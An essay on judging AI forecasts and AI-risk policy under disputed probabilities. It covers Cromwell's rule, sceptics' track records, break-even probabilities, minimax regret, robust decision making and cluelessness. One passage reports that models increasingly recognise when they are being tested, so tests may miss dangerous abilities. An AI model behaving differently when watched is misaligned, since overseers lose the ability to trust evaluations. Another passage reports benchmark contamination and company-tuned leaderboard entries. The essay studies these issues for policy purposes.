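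The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the term "Cromwell's rule" for the advice that people should reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland's general assembly to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley thought we should allow even a one-in-a-million chance that the moon is made of green cheese. If we gave it no chance at all, we wouldn't believe it even if astronauts brought some of the cheese back.

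Few people who say "zero" would ignore the astronauts. More often, people avoid changing their estimate by giving a small number and then judging each new result worthless as evidence. If Tom decides that each finding was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, he will stay at 2%. He may be right about any one of them. But if he would have said the same about every possible finding, no evidence could change his 2%, just as none could change Iris's zero.

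Tom may also have a good reason to raise his estimate less than the table shows. The findings multiply his odds by 125 only if they are independent. If they were three news stories about one experiment, they would count as a single finding, and he should stop at 9%. If they partly overlapped, so that the second and third each only doubled his odds, he should end at 29%.

AI test results often overlap like this. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey that found test questions in the training data of many popular language models. They also describe a study of MMLU, a test made up of exam questions in many subjects. Researchers hid one of the answer options, and GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, possibly because it had been trained on the questions. If a model has been trained on the answers to five tests, its five high scores are weak evidence of its ability, so a sceptic who isn't impressed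 by the fifth may be reasoning well.

### Very low estimates

Someone can be far more doubtful than Tom without being more dogmatic. Suppose a fourth person starts at one in a million. The same three findings should raise her estimate 125-fold, to about 1 in 8,000, though she would probably say "practically impossible" both before and after. Nine such findings would take her to about 66%.

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends estimates like hers of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The essay objects to the common intuition that an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1% or 5% chance if smaller ones have happened. It argues that probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion.

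Like the Yellowstone example, this shows that assigning a tiny probability needn't be arrogant. However, 20 heads are that unlikely only because the tosses are independent. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all the coins have two heads, the chance of 20 heads is about one in a thousand. The essay also argues that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence. That is some evidence against a catastrophe, but there have been too few such revolutions to support a figure like one in a million without further argument.

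### Four questions for a doubter

Since a low number doesn't show whether someone is dogmatic, we have to look at what they do with it:

- Do they give an estimate or a range that could turn out to be wrong?
- Do they say what would change it?
- Do they ask for as much evidence that nothing much will happen as they do for great change?
- Do they revise their view after a miss?

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. A doubter who doesn't know what would change their mind could start with these signs. A sceptic who thinks they are the wrong signs can name better ones. Choosing the signs in advance is important because almost any result looks less impressive once someone has a reason to explain it away.

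Alexander calls it an isolated demand for rigour when someone asks for more evidence from one side than from the other. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), he imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same over time, so these can't be the cows the rancher bought. But when he puts his money in the bank, he expects the banker to recognise him the next day. Alexander objects to people who apply the theory only when it benefits them, but not to people who apply it to everything.

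His other example is a "Science Czar" who has to judge research on the minimum wage. When a team finds that it helps the economy, the Czar asks for stronger statistics, and then for a randomised trial. The team provides both, and he worries about unpublished studies with other results. Each request is reasonable, but he then declares the question settled when somebody finds a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction at six restaurants in Ohio.

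People arguing about AI can apply stricter standards to evidence against their view than to evidence for it. In a 2025 trial by METR, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A sceptic who rejects every benchmark because it isn't real work, but treats this one trial as proof that AI is useless, is applying a double standard. So is an enthusiast who dismisses the trial as small and out of date but accepts whatever AI companies report about their own programmers.

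People often don't question the forecast "nothing much will happen" because it is usually right. Alexander calls rules like this "heuristics that almost always work". One of his examples, quoted in Mowshowitz's reply *Rock is Strong*, is a security guard at a pillow shop who hears a noise now and then. It is always the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander thinks the shop could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it.

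Suppose one of a thousand noises is a robber. A guard who always says it's the wind without checking is right 999 times, while a guard who checks, catches the robber and raises 20 false alarms is right 980 times. But the owner learns something only from the second guard. When he raises the alarm, the chance of a robbery goes from 0.1% to nearly 5%. When the first guard says it's the wind, the chance stays at 0.1%, even if five guards who never check all say so.

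Mowshowitz accepts that a rule like this is fine for someone who only wants an answer that is almost always right. Such a rule is also hard to beat, as the typical XPT participant found when competing with one that always predicted no change. But someone who dismissed every claim about a new technology would have been right about most of them and wrong about electricity. So we should ask whether a sceptic with a long record of correct dismissals ever expected anything to succeed.

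### How some sceptics' claims turned out

The most useful record comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked on AI since 1976. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that many readers had thought him very pessimistic, but that overall he was slightly too optimistic. Later that year he graded several more predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

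The table lists three of his predictions alongside claims by other well-known doubters. These examples are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often sceptics are right.

| Who and when | What they said | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will be able to beat everyone | Failed |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Failed |
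| Gary Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will still often make things up | Held |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis won't serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Very likely to hold |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robot will help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028 | Very likely to hold |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxi service in a major US city will let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032 | Arguably failed |

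Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, speculated that a program good enough to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence and might get bored with chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. By then Hofstadter had already said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He may have learned something about chess, or he may have been protecting his view of machines. But he clearly does revise his beliefs, since he said publicly in 2023 that language models had shaken some of his deepest ones.

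LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because nobody writes such obvious things down. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this example correctly. He could reply that a correct answer doesn't show understanding, but he would then need to say what would. His broader claim that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence is separate and remains unsettled.

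Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, published his claim about GPT-4 a few months before its release. He was right, and later models still make things up. His essay from earlier in 2022, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", is harder to grade. If the wall was a limit on what AI systems can do, they have since gone well past it, but if it was a limit on how far people can rely on them, he still has a case. He would have risked more by naming a task that deep learning wouldn't manage by a certain date.

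The AI researcher François Chollet did something close to that. In 2019 he published ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. When OpenAI's o3 did very well on them in December 2024, he called the result surprising and said that people should revise their intuitions about AI. By February 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, Google's best model was scoring about 85% on a harder version. Chollet has said when he would stop replacing tests with harder ones, which answers the objection that he changes the standard whenever AI meets it. He will accept that AGI exists when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

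Brooks also does well on most of the four questions. Some of his predictions give both an earliest and a latest date, so they fail if the event comes too early or too late. For example, he expected frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and admits he was too optimistic. In 2018 he nearly included a prediction of when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because the price made no sense to him and he had no expertise in it. Many people who find AI's progress baffling are less careful and predict that it will stop.

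He predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, but admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be and was lucky with the year. This is another case of someone predicting roughly when an advance would come without knowing how, though "big thing" is vague enough to fit many developments.

Brooks's grading of his taxi predictions is less convincing. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, already takes passengers between points they choose within the areas it serves. Brooks argues that such services aren't truly driverless, because remote staff can tell the cars what to do. He has a point, since during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But he counted Waymo's kind of service when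 he graded his prediction about 50 cities. By that standard, his prediction about pick-up points has already failed, yet he treats it as still open.

Brooks also graded the predictions for 50 cities and for care robots about 18 months before they were due. He had good reasons, since Waymo planned to serve only about ten major cities by the end of 2026 and nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of the care tasks, but he is still using one forecast to grade another. His newer predictions, for the ten years to 2036, are also vaguer. For instance, he says the dexterity of humanoid robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", which people could argue about for a long time.

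The two clear failures in the table are about what software can do, while Brooks's safest predictions are about machines that have to work among people in the physical world. If that pattern holds more widely, someone whose doubts about robots have been right shouldn't expect the same doubts to be as accurate about mathematics or programming.

### When confident forecasters fail the same test

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, sort people by how sure they are as well as by what they expect. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who don't "skeptics", and divide both into strong and weak:

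| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society (Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil) | It probably will, if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible (Nick Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead, or only living things can be intelligent (Margaret Boden, John Searle) | We can model long-term technological change, but the transformationalists have the wrong model (Theodore Modis) |

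Weak forecasters on either side can more easily answer the four questions, but not all strong skeptics are dogmatic. Fisher and Severini count the economist Daron Acemoglu among the hardest skeptics because he won't forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead. But he does forecast the next ten years, and people can check those forecasts. Strong skeptics are also consistent if they refuse to predict that AI *won't* transform society.

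Narayanan and Kapoor aren't strong skeptics. They object to probabilities of extinction, not to forecasts of AI milestones, and they themselves expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. It is also clear that a record of comparable cases or a well-tested theory should change their minds.

Some of the strong transformationalists' claims are much harder to test. In 1983 Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, was more confident that technology would pass beyond human understanding than he was about how it would happen, which he considered unimportant. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the coming future "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Neither claim can be proved wrong, because neither includes a date or a measure.

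Kurzweil expects his Singularity, the merging of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s. But his theory is compatible with almost anything that happens before then. He says that each technology grows exponentially and then levels off in an S-curve, while new technologies keep total progress exponential, so if chips stop improving, he can treat that as the end of one S-curve. Modis, his long-standing opponent, replies that total progress must level off too, and Kurzweil says they disagree only about when.

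Early data often can't show where growth will level off, or whether it will. Suppose something starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. After five years, it will have reached 31.0 if it eventually levels off at a thousand, 32.0 if it levels off at a million, and 32 if it never does. The claim that every exponential is really an S-curve may be true, but it helps only if the sceptic says where the curve will level off. Modis did so in 2005, when he estimated that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising, though they note that Modis had offered his figure only as a rough notion. The historian Henry Adams made the opposite mistake in 1909, when he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

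Believers in rapid economic change can also explain away awkward evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that a study in Denmark found almost no effect of AI on the labour market through early 2024. Some believers reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity, and others that today's figures aren't evidence about what will happen after AGI. Both replies may be correct, but someone who uses them has to accept that rapid growth in the number of users isn't strong evidence either. They should also say how many years of weak effects would count against their view.

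A forecaster who changes a date isn't necessarily trying to avoid being proved wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and call such revisions healthy. In 2026 he moved it earlier again. He and his colleagues publish their reasons and models, so readers can judge whether new evidence justified each change. Quietly replacing the date each time it came close would be different.

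Fisher and Severini go too far when they put the burden of proof mainly on the transformationalists. They say anyone who expects AGI soon must show that machines can be intelligent, that history follows steady long-term patterns, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. But that growth only has to last until somebody builds AGI. Someone who says AGI won't arrive soon must also show that something will prevent it. Fisher and Severini think science can't settle these questions, but Sarma and colleagues describe evidence that could at least narrow them. For example, we could see whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle kinds of problem that weren't in their training data.

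### Good reasons to discount a forecast

People who forecast AGI aren't a random sample. Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts, and Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' organisers. Only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied. People who think AGI is a silly idea are probably less likely to attend such a conference or answer such a survey. Temperament may also affect forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has attributed his worry about extinction partly to being "mildly depressed".

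Many forecasters also have money at stake, as do the companies that supply much of their evidence. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed considerably from the one it released. We should trust such results less than those of independent testers.

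A forecaster's commercial interest is no reason to believe the opposite of what he predicts. If the head of an AI company would say that AGI is near whether or not it was, his saying so should neither raise nor lower our estimate. People on every side of the debate can also have such motives. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that some executives who warn about AI want regulation that would keep out competitors, and he makes money if governments leave AI alone.

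Loose definitions of AGI are a further reason to discount forecasts, because AI's abilities are so uneven. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions did not clearly differ from other people's or from predictions that had already failed. That is a good reason not to accept a date just because an expert gave it, and it applies equally to experts who say AGI is a century away.

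Finally, forecasts can influence what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about chips became, in his own words, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. The industry then used it to plan research and investment. Fisher and Severini think belief in AGI could work similarly. If companies and governments are convinced somebody will build it, each will want to be first, and their race may bring it about. If such a forecast comes true, that doesn't prove the forecaster understood the technology especially well.

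Sceptical forecasts can have effects too. Sarma and colleagues note that such forecasts may reduce investment and so slow AI down, which would make the sceptics look right. The forecasts may also make people complacent, leaving governments less prepared if AI does advance quickly.

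## How can people decide when the probabilities are disputed?

A government can't wait for forecasters to agree before it decides what to do about AI, because letting companies carry on as they are is also a decision. But it may not need them to agree, because some measures are worth taking, and others aren't, whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.4% or 3%.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A safety measure costs *C* and would remove a share *e* of the risk. On average, the measure prevents a loss of *p* × *e* × *L*, so it is worth its cost if

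*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

The figure on the right is the break-even probability. *C* and *L* can be in dollars, lives or anything else, as long as both use the same unit. If *C* is 1, *e* is 25% and *L* is 200, the break-even probability is 1/(0.25 × 200), or 2%. That lies between the XPT's two median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The table compares three measures that each cost 1:

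| Loss | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 2% | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 25% | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 10% | 5% | No | No |

People who disagree about *p* need to settle their dispute only when the break-even probability falls between their estimates. Similarly, someone with a range of credences needs to narrow that range only when it contains the break-even probability.

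For cheap measures, a dispute over *e*, the fraction of the risk a measure removes, may matter more. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on testing AI systems, and values each of the world's eight billion lives at $1 million. The loss from extinction would be eight million times the cost of the testing. If the testing removed one ten-thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 0.125%. If it removed one hundred-thousandth, the figure would be 1.25%. Two people who both put the risk at 1% could therefore disagree about whether to fund the testing, and nobody has good evidence about which value of *e* is closer to the truth.

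In the formula, *p* must also be the risk without the measure. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of one wiping us out would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Estimates of AI risk often assume precautions too. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12% partly because they expected society to respond to warnings, so a government would be misusing that figure if it treated it as a reason to ignore them.

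### Pascal's wager

A larger loss lowers the break-even probability. If the loss in the example above were two million, a measure that is 25% effective would be worth taking at a probability of two in a million. Some people count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss from extinction, which makes the loss so large that any probability above zero seems enough to justify acting.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. They think similar reasoning has persuaded some people that AI risk should be society's top priority.

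The possibility of an enormous loss supports almost any policy equally well. Restricting AI might prevent extinction, but it might also cause it, for example by delaying a vaccine that AI would have designed in time for a terrible pandemic. If extinction is infinitely bad, restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted both have an infinite expected loss, so we can't compare them. If extinction is extremely but not infinitely bad, the better choice depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and usually nobody knows.

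We could avoid this by ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million, but any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and small risks add up. A thousand independent risks of one in a million amount to a risk of about one in a thousand, which would matter to the designer of a nuclear power station.

Not every argument from high stakes is a version of Pascal's wager, though. People insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening, and most would call that sensible. A 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, without counting anyone unborn. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this argument too, but they dispute the 1% rather than the size of the loss. A government that accepted the 1% might consider stopping AI development altogether, which they think would be very unwise on so little evidence.

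### Choosing without probabilities

Someone who refuses to estimate *p* at all can still use a rule that doesn't need it. Suppose a government has three options, and AI will turn out to be either harmless or dangerous. The costs below are invented, and include both the harm AI does and the price of any precautions:

| Option | Cost if AI is harmless | Cost if AI is dangerous | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Greatest regret |
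|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Adapt on warning signs | 3 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Restrict now | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The maximin rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst costs are 40, 22 and 20, so it selects restricting now. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that this rule is often too conservative. For example, if restricting cost 19 in the harmless case instead of 10, maximin would still lead the government to choose it over adapting. The government would be risking an extra cost of 16 to avoid an extra cost of 2.

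Minimax regret is a less extreme rule. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option in the same circumstances. If AI is dangerous, for example, proceeding costs 40 and restricting, the best option, costs 20, so the regret of proceeding is 20. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is adapting.

Adapting does well only because the table assumes that the warnings come early enough to be useful. If they come late and adapting costs 35 in the dangerous case, its regret there rises to 15. Restricting now would then be the better choice by this measure, because its greatest regret is 10. The same is true whenever adapting costs more than 30 in the dangerous case.

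A rule that ignores probabilities does so even when people agree on them. With late warnings, restricting would be the minimax-regret choice even if everyone thought the dangerous case had a one-in-a-million chance. If that chance were 5%, the average loss would be 2 from proceeding and 10.5 from restricting. Whoever writes the table has to choose which cases to include and will probably leave out those they find too unlikely, so probability judgments still affect the answer without anyone having to defend them.

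Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the rule's recommendation. A worldwide ban, for example, might cost 30 if AI is harmless and 5 if it is dangerous. Adding it to the original table makes the greatest regrets 35 for proceeding, 17 for adapting, 15 for restricting and 30 for the ban. Restricting now beats adapting, although the costs of both are unchanged.

I would not want a government to rely on such a rule alone, but a government can still compare the options at different probabilities. In the original table, adapting has the lowest average cost if the chance of danger is between about 14% and 78%, so someone who says 20% and someone who says 70% could both support it. If the warnings come late, adapting never has the lowest average cost. Proceeding does when the chance of danger is below a third, and restricting does when it is above that, so those two people would no longer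 agree.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches, using minimax regret only where they lack probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 model structures from published research. It averages over uncertain numbers within each structure, then uses minimax regret to deal with disagreement between the structures. This method favored faster cuts in emissions. Nobody could yet do the same for extinction from AI, because there aren't a hundred published models of it to compare.

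### Will the warnings come in time?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that governments face. AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected against harm from AI. The report makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including Narayanan and Kapoor.

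The report gives several reasons why evidence may come late. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and pre-release test results often don't carry over to real use. Models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Companies also keep much of what they know private and have more capable models than the public can use. Even after evidence appears, major legislation usually takes years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

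Acting early can also go wrong. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so a model below the limit may now be more capable than the people who wrote the rule expected. A rule that was reasonable when written can therefore miss the systems it was meant to cover.

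Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about waiting. They argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They say calls for "evidence-based policy" helped industries delay regulation in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. These examples show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but in both cases the danger was real. To judge how often early regulation is right, we would also need to count false alarms.

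Their main recommendation, which doesn't depend on how many there were, is that AI regulation should aim first to help people find and study the risks, and they list 15 ways to do so. We can use the invented costs to estimate what such evidence might be worth. If AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the best option in the original table is adapting, at an average cost of 6.8. A government that could find out the truth before choosing would proceed if AI was harmless and restrict if it was dangerous, at an average cost of 0.2 × 20, or 4. The answer is therefore worth up to 2.8. If warnings would otherwise come late, the best option without the answer is proceeding, at an average cost of 8, so the answer is worth up to 4.

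No real test would be that reliable, and a misleading one could be worse than none. But evidence is worth gathering if it might change the decision, and people who disagree about the risk can often agree to look for such evidence.

A government also has to be able to act on what it learns. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the staff and resources to act early, expand their response if necessary and change it as conditions change. Without them, a government that plans to proceed and adapt to warning signs may be unable to adapt.

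The earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two kinds of arrangement that may ease the dilemma. The first requires particular precautions when new evidence of a risk appears, while the second requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. If a test is inconclusive, the developer can release the model under the first but not under the second.

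### Testing a plan against many futures

A table with two cases leaves out most of what could go wrong. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), Lempert, Popper and colleagues at RAND describe robust decision making, which tests plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. It starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which that plan would fail. They think the usual approach of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it often leaves people arguing about the prediction or relying on a plan that fails when the prediction is wrong.

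They used it with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which provides water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency had written a 25-year plan that didn't consider climate change. The work went as follows:

1. The agency's managers and the people it served discussed their goals, their options and what they were unsure about. They counted the plan as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than expected, including the cost of water shortages.
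2. Analysts used a computer model to work out how the plan would perform in 200 cases, each with different assumptions about such things as rainfall, recycling and the price of imported water.
3. They looked for what the failures had in common. The plan failed in about 120 cases, mainly when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imports more than expected.
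4. They compared ways to fix this weakness. If the agency kept the same plan but checked supplies every five years and acted when the gap between supply and demand grew too large, the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this and also did more to recycle water and store it for dry years, which reduced the failures to 25.

The analysts chose the 200 cases to cover a wide range of assumptions, not because each was equally likely, so the 120 failures don't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. But according to Lempert and colleagues, even people who doubted climate change came to support the new plan. They could see that regular checks would be useful if the climate became drier, without having to agree on how likely that was.

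In another case, the method contradicted a conventional forecast. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of the losses from very large terrorist attacks so that insurers would keep offering cover. Before Congress renewed the scheme in 2007, two government bodies calculated that it would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 assumptions and found that the scheme would save taxpayers money in most combinations. The result depended mainly on how likely a large attack was and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. If the two bodies had assumed almost any payment above zero, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

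The analysts were in effect looking for a break-even point with several unknowns instead of one. They asked what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another, which is also a useful question for AI. People who want companies to proceed and people who want restrictions could each list what would have to be true for their own plan to go badly.

These accounts come from the people who developed the method, and both cases had the kind of model that AI lacks. Engineers can model how rainfall affects a water supply, but nobody has a tested model of how a law would affect the chance of losing control of AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) nevertheless recommends robust decision making for AI. It argues that AI companies' own safety policies control what each company releases, but do little to help different organisations respond together to a crisis.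 Without a good model, a government couldn't conclude much from counting how many simulated futures went well, but it could still rehearse such a crisis to find out whether anyone has the authority to act.

### Forecasts as scenarios

In RAND's 2026 report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues apply a simpler version of this approach. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Language models drafted most of the report, but this advice follows a long tradition of defence planning.

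People who follow this advice still have to judge probabilities. Governments could also prepare for an alien invasion, but they don't because they think one is too unlikely. Calling an event "plausible" is a rough estimate of its probability. But it is easier to agree that AGI within ten years is plausible than on whether its chance is 10% or 50%, and that agreement may be enough to justify cheap preparations.

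Sarma and colleagues also think different policies should depend on different evidence:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security against dangerous abilities, such as help with designing a pathogen | When tests show that a model has the ability, even before its release |
| Support for research, computing and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts say |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When job losses appear, but with the programmes ready beforehand |

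They recommend that governments decide in advance which developments would make them reassess their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks. But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten many tests that researchers expected to last for years, but no single result has dramatically changed policy. They conclude that people can't easily specify the right threshold or response in advance.

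This warning is fair, as the rules based on computing power show. But if passing a threshold leads only to a meeting, a government may decide each time that the result was less impressive than it sounded. A compromise would be to set a default response, such as delaying a model's release, and require officials to give public reasons if they don't follow it.

The report acknowledges that its advice may take too long to follow. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years, and training experts or passing laws can take longer than that. If those forecasts are right, preparations that would be useful on almost any timeline may not be ready before AGI arrives.

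### Who has to justify their estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to forecasts of extinction on political grounds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wanted to stop companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, it would have to explain to the people who benefit from these models why they should give them up. Citing a forecaster's estimate of 3% wouldn't be an explanation unless the forecaster could show where the number came from.

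Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions. Those people must justify their estimates and answer the charge that the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor look less closely at reasons the estimates might be too low, because nobody is using low estimates to argue for limiting freedom.

I think they are right that a government should be able to explain its reasons, but it doesn't follow that only one side has to. People also use low estimates to argue that companies should be free to build systems that might harm everyone else, most of whom never agreed to the risk. In many countries, a company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even though this limits the company's freedom and delays treatment for patients. Reasonable people can disagree about whether AI should be treated like medicines or like ordinary software, and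 appealing to the burden of proof can't settle this, because who bears the burden depends on the answer.

Restrictions can also do harm that is hard to see. Sarma and colleagues point out that large companies can comply with rules more easily than new ones can, and that nobody can count the inventions that people would have made without the rules. They also note that the argument that too little preparation is worse than too much could, in extreme form, justify almost any spending on safety. For security measures, however, they accept the argument and recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines.

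Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Protecting power stations and hospitals from cyberattacks would be an example, because human criminals attack them too. If a measure has other benefits worth *B*, its break-even probability falls to (*C* − *B*)/(*eL*). With the original figures (*C* = 1, *e* = 25%, *L* = 200), other benefits worth 0.9 would lower it from 2% to 0.2%. If the other benefits are worth at least as much as the measure costs, the measure is worth taking even if *p* is zero.

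These measures are a good start, but a government that took no others would be making a mistake. Fire insurance wastes money if the house never burns down, but people are still right to buy it. A reader of the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to do more good than harm if the risk is *high*. Better cybersecurity would pass that test, but it might be nowhere near enough.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would increase the risk, *e* is negative, and restrictions would not be a worthwhile way to prevent extinction whatever the value of *p*. But they need evidence that *e* is negative, just as their opponents need evidence that it is positive. Being unsure of both *p* and *e* gives us as much reason to doubt that we are safer without restrictions as to doubt that restrictions would help.

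### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think this problem affects nearly every decision, because almost anything we do has effects that continue long after we can foresee them. Holding a door open for a stranger might delay her by a few seconds and so change whom she meets and which children are born, and one of their descendants could be a tyrant or a great doctor. The cluelessness objection is that if most of an act's consequences are unpredictable, it is hard to see how anyone could choose between acts by their consequences.

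In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves divides such cases into simple and complex ones. Holding the door is a simple case. It might lead to a tyrant, but so might letting it close, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to. She argues that we can treat these possibilities as cancelling out and decide by the effects we can foresee. Her argument uses the principle of indifference, which is more convincing here than for extinction because every strange consequence of holding the door seems to have a matching consequence of not holding it.

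Complex cases are harder because we have specific reasons to expect indirect effects, but the reasons point in different directions and we can't tell which are stronger. For example, slowing down AI could give researchers time to learn how to control it and governments time to write better laws. It could also let a less careful country take the lead, or let chips accumulate so that progress is more sudden when it resumes. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

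*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If that is right, cluelessness is a problem for charities and parents as well as for governments regulating AI. Most people would probably reject an argument that implied they had no reason to feed their children.

Even in complex cases, being clueless doesn't favour leaving AI alone. Letting companies proceed also has indirect effects, some good and some bad. It might bring cures for diseases sooner, or start a race that leaves too little time for testing. A critic who says we can't know whether a slowdown would do more good than harm has to accept the same about proceeding.

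Collecting more evidence doesn't completely avoid the problem, since a good result on a safety test might make a company overconfident. But some effects of testing are much easier to check than the long-run effects of a slowdown. Researchers can give a test to models with known faults and count how many of the faults it catches. If it misses most of them, a government will know, before it has to make an irreversible decision, not to rely on the test.
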